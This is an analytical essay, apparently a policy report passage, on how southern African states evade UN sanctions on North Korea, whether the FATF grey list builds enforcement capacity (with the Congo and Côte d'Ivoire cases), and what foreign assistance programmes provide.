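Tycho van der Hoog's *Defying United Nations Sanctions* (2022) gives three reasons why governments in southern Africa still deal with North Korea. Some feel they owe it for past support, some depend on it to maintain old weapons, and some enforce the sanctions too weakly to keep its agents out.

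### What every state has to do

The sanctions make each government responsible for its territory, its citizens and any ship that flies its flag. UN Security Council resolution 2397, for example, requires states to stop their flagged ships from delivering more than a set amount of crude oil to North Korea, even if the oil comes from another country. A government may therefore have to police a ship that its officials have never seen.

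| Duty | Who has to act | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect North Korean cargo and seize banned goods | Customs and port authorities | False shipping papers; arms hidden under ore |
| Expel agents of sanctioned companies and send home workers who earn income | Foreign, immigration and labour ministries | Diplomats who double as sales agents; papers that record North Koreans only as "Korean" |
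| Close North Korean bank accounts and freeze the assets of sanctioned companies | Banks and their supervisors | New companies with local names; cash carried by hand |
| End arms deals and military or police training | Defence ministry, police and presidency | Building firms that front for arms dealers; contracts left to run until they expire |
| Refuse North Korean ships and strike them off the register | Ship registry, sometimes a private company | Owners on paper in third countries; location transmitters switched off |

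The UN Panel of Experts (2017), which investigated violations for the Security Council's sanctions committee, found that North Korean diplomats played key roles in banned sales, finance and shipping. A former diplomat told van der Hoog that the country's embassies in Africa have had to earn money to stay open since the 1990s. Diplomatic immunity makes smuggling by diplomats harder to detect. In 2015, Mozambique arrested a North Korean diplomat and a taekwondo master who were carrying $99,300 in cash and 4.5 kg of rhino horn.

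Ending military cooperation depends less on detection than the other duties do, because a defence ministry already knows whom it has hired. However, the ministry that has to end the cooperation is usually also the customer.

### A munitions factory in Namibia

North Korea supported SWAPO, the liberation movement that has governed Namibia since independence in 1990. From about 2000, Namibia's government gave an extraordinary number of contracts to Mansudae, a North Korean state construction firm, according to 38 North's *The 2016 UN Panel of Experts Report* (2016). Mansudae built a cemetery for war heroes, the president's offices and a history museum. Van der Hoog thinks Namibia awarded these projects partly in return for North Korea's political support, and notes that it awarded some of them without an open tender.

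Mansudae also worked for the Namibian military, alongside KOMID, North Korea's main arms dealer. A Mansudae subsidiary helped build a munitions factory in Windhoek between 2002 and 2005, according to New Era's *Namibia offers full explanation to UN*. That was before the sanctions began, but Mansudae started a second factory at the Oamites military base in 2010, and Namibia told the Panel that work continued until April 2015. KOMID supplied pressure tanks and machinery that could be used to make explosives and propellants. In January 2015, Mansudae asked a Namibian bank for $280,000 in cash as "travel expenses" for 14 employees, so that each could carry $20,000 home.

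Namibia said it had not known that Mansudae was linked to KOMID. This is hard to believe of the defence ministry, since a KOMID document named the Namibian Defence Force as the recipient of the machinery. The deputy prime minister knew about the factory but denied that it broke the sanctions, according to the freekorea.us blog post *Top Namibian official visits Pyongyang* (2016). The Panel disagreed. Namibia had a better case on its monuments, because the Council did not ban North Korean statues until November 2016.

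In June 2016, Namibia announced that it was ending its dealings with both companies. The Panel asked for confirmation, and its coordinator, Hugh Griffiths, complained that Namibia had not answered specific questions for more than a year, according to Africanews' *Namibia denies claims that it is maintaining ties with North Korea* (2017). But 242 North Koreans left the country in 2017, and other firms took over the unfinished buildings.

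The departures suggest that Namibia could have met at least its duty to end these contracts all along. Its government had a reason to cooperate with North Korea and chose to until the publicity became embarrassing. Van der Hoog considers naming and shaming useful in this case. Training more customs officers would have made little difference, because the state itself had ordered the goods.

### Old weapons and scarce doctors

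Many African armies still use tanks, radars and missiles from the Cold War. North Korea made or copied similar equipment and repairs it cheaply, and few other suppliers offer the same service. In November 2013, a company controlled by Mozambique's government signed a $6 million contract with a North Korean firm. The contract covered T-55 tanks, an air-defence missile system, early-warning radar and parts for portable missiles. The man who signed for North Korea was also third secretary at its embassy in South Africa. Mozambique had not answered the Panel's questions by the time of the 2017 report.

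Tanzania shows how this dependence can outlast a promise to comply. It signed a €10.49 million contract with the same North Korean firm to repair missile systems and a radar. The government told the UN in 2014 that it had ended its military ties, but cooperation appears to have resumed in 2016 and 2017. Because the sanctions require an army to dismiss its North Korean mechanics without providing replacements, Van der Hoog recommends that outside governments offer alternatives to North Korean services, especially in defence.

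Dependence is a weaker excuse for military training, because many countries can provide it. When the Panel visited Angola in September 2016, 12 North Koreans were teaching the Presidential Guard martial arts and parade drill. North Korea had been training the guard since about 1990. The Panel told Angolan officials that this broke the sanctions, and 152 North Koreans left in 2017 after international pressure. Uganda reported openly that North Koreans were training its air force under a contract that ran until March 2018. It promised not to renew two police contracts, but apparently considered itself entitled to finish the air force contract.

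Medical work is the most sympathetic case. Mozambique employed 97 North Korean doctors, mainly in primary care, according to 38 North's *Not All Overseas Income Is Alike* (2026). After asking what resolution 2397 required, the government suspended the agreement and decided not to renew the doctors' contracts. Complying hurt patients because the doctors were hard to replace. In Abuja, Nigeria, by contrast, a North Korean hospital operated without registration and took payments through its manager's personal bank account. The main failure there was in ordinary inspection, since the hospital closed only after press reports led regulators to look into it.

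### The Jie Shun and Cambodia's flag

On 11 August 2016, Egypt stopped a cargo ship called the Jie Shun south of the Suez Canal. Inspectors found 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades and their parts under about 2,300 tonnes of iron ore. It was the largest ammunition seizure in the history of the sanctions. The shipping papers described the crates as parts for an underwater pump, and the shipper's address was a hotel in the Chinese port of Dalian.

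The ship had a North Korean captain and flew the flag of Cambodia, one of the world's least developed countries. Cambodia ran an open registry, which lets foreigners register ships for a fee. The registry was a joint venture between the government and a South Korean company, Cosmos Group, according to research by the non-profit C4ADS cited in the freekorea.us blog post *Leaked U.N. report reveals record seizure of North Korean arms last August* (2017). The registry had given the Cambodian flag to more than 40 North Korean ships.

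The Jie Shun's ownership was deliberately confusing. A Chinese businessman first registered the ship in Cambodia in 2012, and North Korean officers and crew then took it over. A company in the Marshall Islands operated it. RUSI (2021) traced the wider corporate network mainly to Chinese companies and individuals in Hong Kong and Dalian, where Cambodia had no power to arrest anyone.

A clerk in Phnom Penh could not have seen the grenades, but a registry can ask who commands a ship, and North Koreans had commanded this one under Cambodia's flag. The Panel later recommended that the Council forbid all registries to accept ships with North Korean officers. For a small registry, checking the officers' nationality would be much easier than tracing an owner through several countries.

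Cambodia removed the Jie Shun from its registry on 28 August 2016, 17 days after the seizure. The ship's registration was due to expire that day, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Nation's maritime scheme aided North Korea*, so removing it may have taken no special effort. The government had promised that month to take back control of the registry, but it never replied to the Panel about the ship. Cambodia may have lacked the skill to investigate each ship, but it had also chosen to sell its flag through a business that earned money by registering ships and had little reason to turn them away.

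*Alleged Sanctions Violations of UNSC Resolutions on North Korea for 2019/2020* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2020) lists Sierra Leone and Togo among the countries with the most alleged violations in the Panel's reports for 2019 and early 2020. Sierra Leone had registered a ship that another state had removed from its register, which the sanctions explicitly prohibit. Palau, with fewer than 20,000 people, did better. When a ship on Palau's register stopped transmitting its location, the registry tried to track it and asked Chinese port authorities to hold it for inspection. The diligence of a registry's staff therefore appears to matter more than the size of the state.

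### How far the three motives explain the cases

Historical ties to North Korea are a good explanation for why Namibia hired North Koreans to build monuments, and the need for maintenance explains why Mozambique hired them to work on its tanks. Weak enforcement explains how North Korean agents succeed, but not why a government would hire them.

Van der Hoog cites a case from The Sentry, an investigative group, in which two North Koreans set up a construction company in the Democratic Republic of Congo and opened a dollar account at a local bank. Official documents recorded them as "Korean", with the country code for South Korea. A bank employee who checked their passports properly could have caught this. But the men also had close ties to local officials and won public contracts, so poor checks may not have been the only thing that protected them.

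Van der Hoog relied on UN reports, archives and an interview with one former diplomat, and concentrated on countries where North Korea was active. This method can show that the motives exist, but not how common each one is. Governments with similar histories made different choices. Botswana had bought a monument from Mansudae, but it cut ties with North Korea in 2014 after a UN inquiry into human rights there. Zimbabwe is itself under Western sanctions, and its leaders tend to see sanctions as a tool for regime change.

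He argues that African governments and regional bodies should lead the response, and suggests starting with South Africa, because the North Korean embassy in Pretoria has served as a hub for deals in neighbouring countries. He also proposes training port officials and bank auditors, and funding African journalists to investigate the trade. Training would help in cases like the Congolese bank account, but much less where the president's office is the client.

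### Do countries with weak controls appear more often?

If weak controls attract North Korean business, the countries in the Panel's reports should have worse controls than other countries. Albright and colleagues, at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, counted more than 250 alleged violations between February 2019 and February 2020, involving 62 countries and territories. They compared these with their institute's Peddling Peril Index, which ranks 200 countries and territories by the strength of their trade controls:

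| Group | Average score (of 1,300) | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 in the index | 489 | 443 |
| The 62 with alleged violations | 475 | 423 |
| The nine with alleged military cooperation | 211 | Not given |

The 62 countries scored only 14 points below the average for all 200, or about 1% of the points available. That average includes the 62, so it is fairer to compare them with the other 138, but those would average only about 495. A gap this small is poor evidence that weak trade controls lead to violations in general.

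The gap for military cooperation is much larger, and eight of the nine states had inadequate export control laws. But the nine include Iran, Syria and Eritrea. A government that wants North Korean weapons has little reason to set up arms trade controls, so unwillingness could explain both the low score and the violations.

The largest offenders were not weak states. China accounted for over 60 alleged violations, almost a quarter of the total, and Hong Kong for over 20. Russia, Indonesia and Sierra Leone each had at least ten. An average across countries obscures this, because it gives a state with one minor allegation the same weight as China. The count probably understates China's role, since it records more than 100 shipments of North Korean sand to Chinese ports as a single violation.

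A country's presence on the list also does not prove that its government did anything wrong. Austria is listed partly because of North Korean footballers, and Albright and colleagues also praise it for preventing a violation. A Bulgarian company may not have known that its Chinese partner was a front. Some allegations rest only on trade statistics, and several governments replied that a customs clerk had entered the wrong country. Albright and colleagues left out cases that a government had explained, so a country whose ministry had too few staff to answer the Panel's letter was more likely to stay on the list.

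The index also matches the sanctions imperfectly because it measures trade controls, while many of the alleged violations involved restaurants, medical workers, bank representatives or ship registration. A country could therefore license missile parts effectively and still allow a North Korean restaurant to operate.

### What replaced the Panel

Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate in March 2024, so the Council's committee no longer has its own investigators. The sanctions remain in force. The committee still maintains its sanctions list and amended one entry on 13 November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

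In October 2024, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to fill the gap in monitoring UN sanctions on North Korea. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, in October 2025, covered hacking and remote IT work. It estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of that year, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025).

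MSMT's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, almost seven years after the deadline for sending them home. It estimates that they earned the government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The wide ranges show how uncertain these figures are. MSMT relies on information from its members and public sources, and acknowledges that it can't independently verify every media report it uses.

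MSMT estimates that China and Russia host between 35,000 and 100,000 of these workers, while all other host countries combined have about 600 to 1,280, less than 2% of the total. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) lists Cameroon, Guinea, Niger, Tanzania and Uganda among the other hosts. If these figures are roughly right, poor states could expel every North Korean worker and barely reduce North Korea's labour income. These states' ship registries and arms contracts may matter more.

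MSMT has had some success getting governments to act. It notified 35 governments before publishing the 2026 report and gave them a chance to respond. After the 2025 report, Argentina froze some assets and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger. Laos set up a national committee and said that 19 of the North Koreans identified by MSMT had left by 2025, but denied that several of the named companies existed.

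### What weaker states lost

The Panel had the authority of a UN body when it advised governments on what the sanctions required. It told officials in Angola and Uganda directly that their training contracts violated the sanctions. MSMT's members can give similar advice, but only as foreign governments. The Security Council urged all states to cooperate with the Panel but has not urged them to cooperate with MSMT.

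The source of a finding also affects how easily a government can dismiss it. The eight experts who signed the Panel's 2017 report included a Russian, a Chinese and a South African. MSMT's 11 members are all rich countries, and none is in Africa. North Korea has called it a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). An African official who wants to cancel a contract with an old ally would probably find a UN report more useful than an MSMT one when arguing with colleagues.

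The new reports also cover less ground. The Panel reported twice a year on subjects ranging from shipping to statues, while MSMT had published three reports by September 2026, each on a different subject. A small ship registry, for example, learns little about suspicious vessels from a report on IT workers. Banks and registries with no investigators of their own must now piece together information from several governments, companies and research groups.

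Many governments ignored the Panel's letters, however, and the Security Council often failed to adopt its recommendations, according to King's College London's *Report of the UN panel of Experts on North Korea* (2017). Evasion grew while the Panel was still at work. The UN Panel's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2019) described a "massive increase" in illegal transfers of fuel and coal between ships at sea.

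This makes it hard to judge how much harm the Panel's closure has done. A human rights group in Seoul alleges that North Korea's coal and mineral exports have accelerated since the Russian veto (DZRH News, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). But the trade runs through China and Russia, and Russia's closer military relationship with North Korea could explain part of the increase. MSMT's members want the Council to restore the Panel with its former strength and structure (statement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions, *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers*, 2026), but Russia could veto that too.

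## Does the FATF grey list build real capacity?

Governments that ignored the UN Panel's letters about North Korea usually faced few consequences. FATF has more leverage, because foreign banks treat a place on its grey list as a warning. Of the 11 sub-Saharan African states on the list in 2023, according to U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, nine had completed their reform plans and left by November 2026. One of the nine was Mali, which had still not sent the 1540 Committee a first report more than 20 years after the deadline.

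The grey list clearly gets governments to act, but it is less clear whether they become better at catching criminals, or whether any improvement is worth the lost investment.

### How a country gets onto the list and off it

Under the rules for the evaluation round that began in 2013, FATF may review a country if its mutual evaluation meets any one of these tests:

- 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations have a failing grade.
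- At least three of six key Recommendations have a failing grade. These six cover the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorist assets, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.
- At least nine of the 11 effectiveness outcomes have a low or moderate grade, and at least two of them are low.
- At least six outcomes have a low grade.

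Poor countries usually trigger the third test. Eight of the nine poorer countries in the January 2025 sample failed at least nine outcomes, so better laws alone would probably not have kept them out of a review.

The country then has a year to fix the problems. If it makes too little progress, FATF and the regional body draw up an action plan, ask for a high-level political commitment to it, and publish the country's name on the grey list. FATF announces changes to the list after its meetings in February, June and October. U4 reports that countries typically need two to five years to get off the list.

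Once FATF judges that a country has substantially completed its plan, assessors visit. According to FATF's June 2026 statement, they check that reforms have begun, that officials are sustaining them, and that political commitment remains. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a new unit can be operating before it has achieved much.

A government that stops cooperating risks being put on the black list, and FATF asks other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to those on it. Only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on it in October 2026. Cameroon and Haiti had missed all their deadlines by June 2026, and FATF only encouraged them to continue. *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial regulator Finanssivalvonta, reports that FATF was sterner with Vietnam in October, expressing "significant concern" about the pace of reform and threatening further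 steps. For a struggling government that keeps cooperating, the usual penalty for failure is more time on the grey list.

### Why banks react without a sanction

FATF doesn't ask banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries. In its statements, it tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers and asks governments to protect humanitarian aid and remittances, the money that migrants send home.

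However, banks have their own reasons to be cautious. A bank in Kinshasa usually needs an account with a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent, to make payments in dollars. Suppose the correspondent earns $100,000 a year from the account and grey-listing adds $150,000 in compliance work. The correspondent then loses money even if every Congolese customer is honest, and it risks a fine if one is not. It can avoid both the loss and the risk by closing the account.

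Regulators add to the pressure. After the October 2026 meeting, the US Treasury's financial crime office told American banks to consider FATF's position when they reviewed their risk policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Investors may also treat the list as a guide to risk and put their money elsewhere. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement" because banks and investors, rather than FATF, impose the penalty.

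### What a listing costs

The most cited estimate comes from a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Kida and Paetzold. They used machine learning to compare countries' capital flows and found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when FATF listed a country. According to U4, they separately estimated falls of 3% for foreign direct investment and 2.9% for portfolio investment, such as shares and bonds.

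Researchers at the Inter-American Development Bank found a much smaller effect. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, combined data on bank transactions, capital flows and currency markets, and used two methods:

1. They estimated what each country's flows would have been without a listing, with an algorithm choosing the relevant economic controls from a large set. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP.
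2. They looked for a sudden change on the date when FATF published its decision. A country's laws and economy rarely change overnight, so a jump at that date probably comes from the announcement. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

In an economy that produces $10 billion a quarter, the first estimate amounts to $130 million to $260 million in lost inflows each quarter. Outflows showed smaller and less consistent changes. After FATF removed a country from the list, its inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that banks take longer to rebuild correspondent relationships than to end them.

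A third group of researchers compared periods on and off the list in 177 countries between 2000 and 2020, controlling for differences between countries that did not change over time. Development aid and World Bank lending appeared to fall while a country was listed and to stay lower after it left. Some banking indicators improved, including bad loans and risk premiums. These are correlations, and the researchers warned that the same underlying problems could explain both the listing and the financial changes.

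Other studies found narrower effects or none. Collin and colleagues (2016) used records from SWIFT, the bank messaging network, and found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent. Mariani and Nel, who tried to predict what listing would cost South Africa, found no evidence that Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia lost capital inflows after they were listed.

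### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Lagarda and Verastegui wanted to isolate the extra effect of the formal listing, so their publication-date estimate leaves out earlier losses. A country's evaluation appears at least a year before the listing, and cautious banks may already have reduced their business there by the time it is listed. The total loss from a bad evaluation could therefore be larger than their estimate.

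The IMF estimate may instead overstate the list's effect. FATF lists countries because they have weak controls, and those weaknesses might have driven investors away without any list. If the statistical model doesn't fully adjust for this, the estimate will include losses that the list didn't cause.

Annual data can also hide a drop that lasts a few months. An average over 20 years also mixes a harsher version of the list with a milder one. Between 2000 and 2006, FATF labelled countries "non-compliant", while it now stresses that listed countries are working to improve.

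A study's results also depend on which countries it includes. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies, especially those open to trade and foreign capital. A study with many offshore centres in its sample could easily find a smaller effect. The absence of an effect in three African countries is weak evidence against one, because investment in a small economy can swing widely when a single mine or gas project begins.

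The Inter-American Development Bank's estimate is a more convincing measure of the list's own effect, because its second method uses the timing of the announcement. The IMF's average is about three to six times the Bank's range for the first method, which is hard to attribute to the list alone. Both figures measure falls in inflows, not losses of national income. A country whose inflows fall by 2% of GDP has less foreign money to invest or lend, but its economy does not necessarily shrink by 2%.

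### Congo's four years on the list

The Democratic Republic of the Congo is one of the world's least developed countries and a major producer of cobalt and copper. FATF put it on the grey list in October 2022. Earlier that month, before the listing was official, the finance minister, Nicolas Kazadi, had assured the cabinet that he would follow FATF's technical recommendations, according to BusinessLIVE's *Financial crime watchdog to put DRC on its greylist* (2022).

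Doudou Fwamba, who was finance minister when Congo left the grey list, said the country's action plan contained 23 measures. FATF concluded in June 2026 that the government had substantially completed the plan and summarised the results as five reforms. Assessors visited in September, although a public health emergency had made the timing uncertain. On 30 October, FATF removed Congo from the list along with Côte d'Ivoire, Bulgaria and Monaco.

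Côte d'Ivoire took only two years. The two countries' reforms, as FATF described them in June, were quite different:

| Area | Congo (listed October 2022) | Côte d'Ivoire (listed October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and strategy | Finished a national risk assessment and adopted a strategy | Not mentioned |
| Supervision | Named supervisors for all non-financial sectors and began a risk-based plan | Improved supervision of banks and other businesses |
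| Financial intelligence | Gave its unit adequate resources and built its analytical skills | Police used intelligence more; the unit passed on better information |
| Investigations and prosecutions | Strengthened the capabilities of the authorities | Showed a sustained rise in the number of cases |
| Company ownership | Not mentioned | Improved checks and access to records, and penalized violations |
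| UN financial sanctions | Showed that it was carrying them out effectively | Strengthened the legal framework |

Much of Congo's list covers what a government needs before it can pursue cases. For example, Congo had to decide who supervised lawyers or estate agents, while Côte d'Ivoire had to supervise them better. The difference may be sensible, since a country can't prosecute many launderers without a working intelligence unit. But the two countries did not have to achieve the same things to leave the grey list.

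There is little evidence that Congo now catches more criminals. FATF credited it with stronger investigators and prosecutors, but not with more investigations or convictions, and none of the five reforms mentions confiscation. Neither the June statement nor the report on the minister's announcement by Radio Okapi, a Congolese station, in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) gives figures for any of these. Five lines can't fully describe 23 measures, so the plan may have included targets for cases, but removal from the grey list does not itself show that the number of cases rose.

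Congo's latest technical review doesn't settle whether the grey list builds real capacity either. FATF's *Democratic Republic of Congo's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2026) introduces a March 2026 regional report on shortcomings in technical compliance. The country's effectiveness grades presumably still date from its 2020 evaluation. The best evidence for new capacity is FATF's finding that the intelligence unit now has adequate resources. The unit's budget and staff numbers over the next few years will show whether those resources last.

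For Côte d'Ivoire, FATF did find a sustained rise in money-laundering and terrorist-financing cases, and said the cases matched the country's risks. This is better evidence of practical results, although FATF didn't specify in its statement how large the rise was or how many cases ended in conviction.

Both governments now hope for easier access to foreign finance. Fwamba expects better relations between Congolese banks and their correspondents, and allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports similar hopes in Abidjan. If the two countries recover at the average rate Lagarda and Verastegui found, some of the lost business will not return soon.

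### Countries that came back

Some countries have been grey-listed twice. FATF first listed Uganda in 2013. Uganda set up a Financial Intelligence Authority in 2014 and passed a series of laws and regulations on money laundering and terrorism. FATF removed it from the list in November 2017, then listed it again in February 2020. U4 reports that Uganda's evaluation had graded it non-compliant on 21 of the 40 Recommendations.

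Kenya and Nigeria have also been on the list twice since 2011, according to RUSI. Bolivia returned in June 2025, 14 years after its first listing.

Between the two listings, FATF added requirements and began to grade results as well as laws, so a country could keep every reform it made in 2011 and still fail a decade later. These governments may also have been listed again partly because they passed laws to escape the list and then stopped trying.

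A second listing suggests that the first plan did not create a system able to keep up, more than it suggests that the plan's reforms disappeared. Uganda's financial intelligence authority survived between the country's two listings and in 2019 joined the Egmont Group, an international network of financial intelligence units, but one working office was not enough to lift the rest of the system above FATF's thresholds.

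In Oeil d'Afrique's *Liste grise du GAFI* (2026), the Congolese banker Joël Makangu warned that FATF could relist Congo if banks, companies and citizens did not keep the reforms working from day to day.

### Does a listing reduce terrorism?

In Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, the financial intelligence specialist Jessica Davis describes an analysis of terrorism, one of the outcomes that FATF's system should ultimately affect. Davis used data up to 2018 on the number of terrorist attacks in each country and the number of people they killed or injured. Davis analyzed these counts with negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are small in most countries and very large in a few.

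The model compared levels of terrorism with whether a country had been on the grey or black list three years earlier, to allow time for reforms and assistance to work. It also accounted for earlier attacks, the quality of regulation, remittances, autocratic government and the year the country signed the terrorist financing convention. Even after three years, terrorism was rising in listed countries. The result was statistically significant in seven of the model's eight versions.

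This finding counts against any claim that listing makes a country safer quickly. It does not show that listing causes terrorism, since FATF may be more likely to list countries where terrorism is already getting worse. Including earlier attacks in the model reduces this problem but may not remove it. Davis calls the findings preliminary and does not recommend abandoning the process.

The number of attacks is also a poor measure of state capacity, because a country could gain competent financial investigators while an insurgency spreads for military or political reasons. Fracassi and colleagues found a rise in detected money-laundering cases, which is closer to a measure of capacity. But they studied evaluations rather than listings, so their finding doesn't show what the grey list adds.

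### Political attention or countable results?

Supporters of the list argue that it gets attention from politicians who would otherwise leave the subject to a junior official. A finance minister will find it harder to ignore banks closing accounts than a recommendation to hire analysts. Kazadi's assurance to the Congolese cabinet and Mali's record both fit this argument. Mali completed the plan even though soldiers ruled the country for most of its three and a half years on the list. Its government had the officials to meet an international body's demands when it had enough reason to.

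Pressure can also bring funding. In the year before it was listed, South Africa passed a financial crime law and allocated 14 billion rand (about $740 million) in a budget statement to agencies that fight such crime. U4 does not say how much of this was new spending, and the government may have funded some of it anyway after years of corruption scandals. But few governments promise that much to improve a report to the UN. South Africa is much richer than Congo or Mali, though, and a poorer government under the same pressure has less to spend.

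Critics object that assessors reward what they can count, such as a finished risk assessment, a list of supervisors or a rising number of investigations. Angola's action plan calls for "an increase" in money-laundering investigations and prosecutions. Police could meet such a target by opening many easy cases against small offenders while leaving politically connected offenders alone. The "rhino horn" study also found that FATF's attention improved technical compliance more than broader governance.

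FATF has tried to prevent this. Many action plans require cases that match the country's main risks, and Bolivia's plan requires work on serious crimes beyond corruption and drug trafficking. Lebanon has to show more court rulings as well as more investigations. These targets are better than a simple count, but meeting them is still weak evidence that the police can sustain complex investigations after the assessors leave, particularly if the government diverted staff from other work to finish the plan.

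The list also seems better at speeding up reform in countries with a functioning government than at creating one. FATF listed Congo, Mozambique and Tanzania together in October 2022. Tanzania left in June 2025 and Mozambique followed that October, a year before Congo. South Sudan's deadline had passed by early 2024, when RUSI saw no realistic prospect of its early removal because of insecurity. The country was still on the list in late 2026. U4 reports that observers blamed Senegal's slow progress on limited technical skills, the widespread use of cash and too little money to train financial staff. Banks don't fix those problems by avoiding Senegal, and the loss of business may make them worse.

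There is evidence that the grey list gets political attention, which in some countries has led to new offices and budgets. There is much less evidence that countries can enforce their laws well by the time they leave the list. To show that, FATF would need to publish comparable figures for staff, convictions and confiscated assets from before the listing, at removal and several years later.

### The October 2024 reform

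Critics had long argued that FATF's tests measured how far a country fell short, but not whether its failures endangered anyone else. In early 2024, 12 of the 21 jurisdictions on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa. RUSI's Fatima Alsancak argued that FATF should concentrate on countries that matter to the global financial system, and noted that the European Union generally leaves the least developed countries off its own list unless they pose a specific threat.

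FATF (2024) announced new criteria in October for prioritizing countries for review. A country that fails its evaluation now gets priority only if it is a FATF member, is on the World Bank's high-income list, or has more than $10 billion in financial assets, a threshold that was previously $5 billion. The income test exempts countries with two or fewer banks, which mainly helps very small jurisdictions.

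Least developed countries do not get priority even if their financial sectors exceed the threshold, unless FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk. In that case, they may have two years instead of one to improve before a possible listing. FATF expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next evaluation cycle.

The reform applies only to the new evaluation round, so it came too late for many countries. FATF listed Angola in the same month that it announced the new rules, and Laos and Nepal four months later. All three were least developed countries at the time. The African share of the list has still fallen sharply, mostly because countries finished their plans under the old rules. After the removals of October 2026, only four of the 18 remaining jurisdictions were in sub-Saharan Africa: Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan.

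FATF accepted much of the criticism by changing the criteria. It acknowledged that a poor country can have serious weaknesses without posing much danger to the international financial system, and that one year is too short for some governments. It also described the reform as a way to "relieve pressures" on the least developed countries. That is hard to reconcile with its usual claim that listing benefits the listed countries, because if listing reliably built capacity without undue burden, sparing the poorest states would deprive them of help.

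Congo might not have been exempt under the new rules. It is a least developed country, but it has armed groups in the east and a large mineral trade, so FATF could well have found a significant risk. The exception for significant risk is necessary because criminals could otherwise move their business to exempt countries, as traffickers moved from Dubai to Malaysia when Dubai tightened its controls. But how much the new rules help poor states depends on how strictly FATF defines "significant".

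FATF went further in October 2026, agreeing to adapt mutual evaluations for some developing countries, train assessors to focus more on risk, and encourage work on local capacity, according to Agence Afrique's *La Côte d’Ivoire et la RDC retirées officiellement de la liste grise*. These changes could spare a small ministry from spending time on rules that hardly affect its economy. But a minister in an exempt country will find it harder to use the threat of grey-listing to win money for an intelligence unit. For the unit to grow, more of the money and persuasion will have to come from donors or from the government's own concern about crime.

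## What does foreign assistance achieve?

For more than twenty years, donors have trained officials, helped write laws and delivered equipment so that poorer states can carry out their security duties. They publish many figures on this work, but few on whether partner countries stop more shipments or win more cases afterwards. Aid budgets have tightened since 2025.

### The main programmes

Six programmes and networks provide much of the help with weapons controls and counter-terrorism:

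| Programme | Who runs it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1540 matching system | The 1540 Committee | Contacts between states that need help and providers that offer it; some help with drafting |
| Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) | US State Department | Training for border officers and investigators, port equipment, help with setting up licensing offices |
| Partner-to-Partner (P2P) | European Union | Export control projects in which European specialists work with officials abroad |
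| UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) | United Nations | Legal advice and training for police, prosecutors and judges |
| UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) | United Nations | Training, advice and software, for example to screen air passengers |
| Global Partnership | About 30 governments, led by the G7 | A forum where members coordinate weapons security projects that they fund themselves |

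EXBS covers most stages of enforcement. *Export Control and Related Border Security*, an entry in the White House budget office's inventory of federal programmes, says that EXBS teaches officers to detect, stop, investigate and prosecute illegal transfers. The entry charts spending for fiscal years 2023 to 2025 but does not report how many transfers partner countries stopped.

Donors' programmes also overlap. New Paradigms Forum's *Reforming Nonproliferation Programming* describes a second State Department office that helps partner countries enforce Security Council resolutions, and the US energy and defence departments have run related programmes. A small customs service may therefore deal with several American offices as well as European and UN ones.

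The published budgets are hard to compare. The Global Partnership began in 2002 with a pledge of up to $20 billion over ten years. Much of the early money went to destroying or securing Cold War weapons and materials in Russia, so the pledge is a poor guide to what donors spend on customs officers in Africa or the Pacific.

The UN's programmes are much smaller. UNOCT received $19.3 million from 28 donors in 2024. Its counter-terrorism centre had 39 projects in 2019 and helped 61 states in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Options on ways to assess the impact and progress made* (2019). Divided equally among 61 states, the 2024 donations would come to a little over $300,000 each. That might pay for a series of courses, but it would not be enough to run a border agency.

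### Matching requests with offers

The 1540 Committee's own experts can help a government with drafting, but only as far as the Committee's resources and donations allow, according to the 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*. For other kinds of help, the Committee acts as a clearing house. UNICRI (2024), a UN institute that studies crime and justice, explains how a state applies, and the Committee describes what happens next:

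1. The government decides whether it wants drafting help from the Committee or a project with an outside provider.
2. It fills in a form that describes the need, the paragraph of the resolution that the need falls under, and any related help it has already had.
3. Its mission in New York sends the form to the Committee's chair with a formal diplomatic note. The government can also put the request in a national report or action plan.
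4. The Committee publishes the request and sends it to providers.
5. If a provider is interested, it works out a project with the government.

No provider has to respond, because resolution 1540 only invites states to help.

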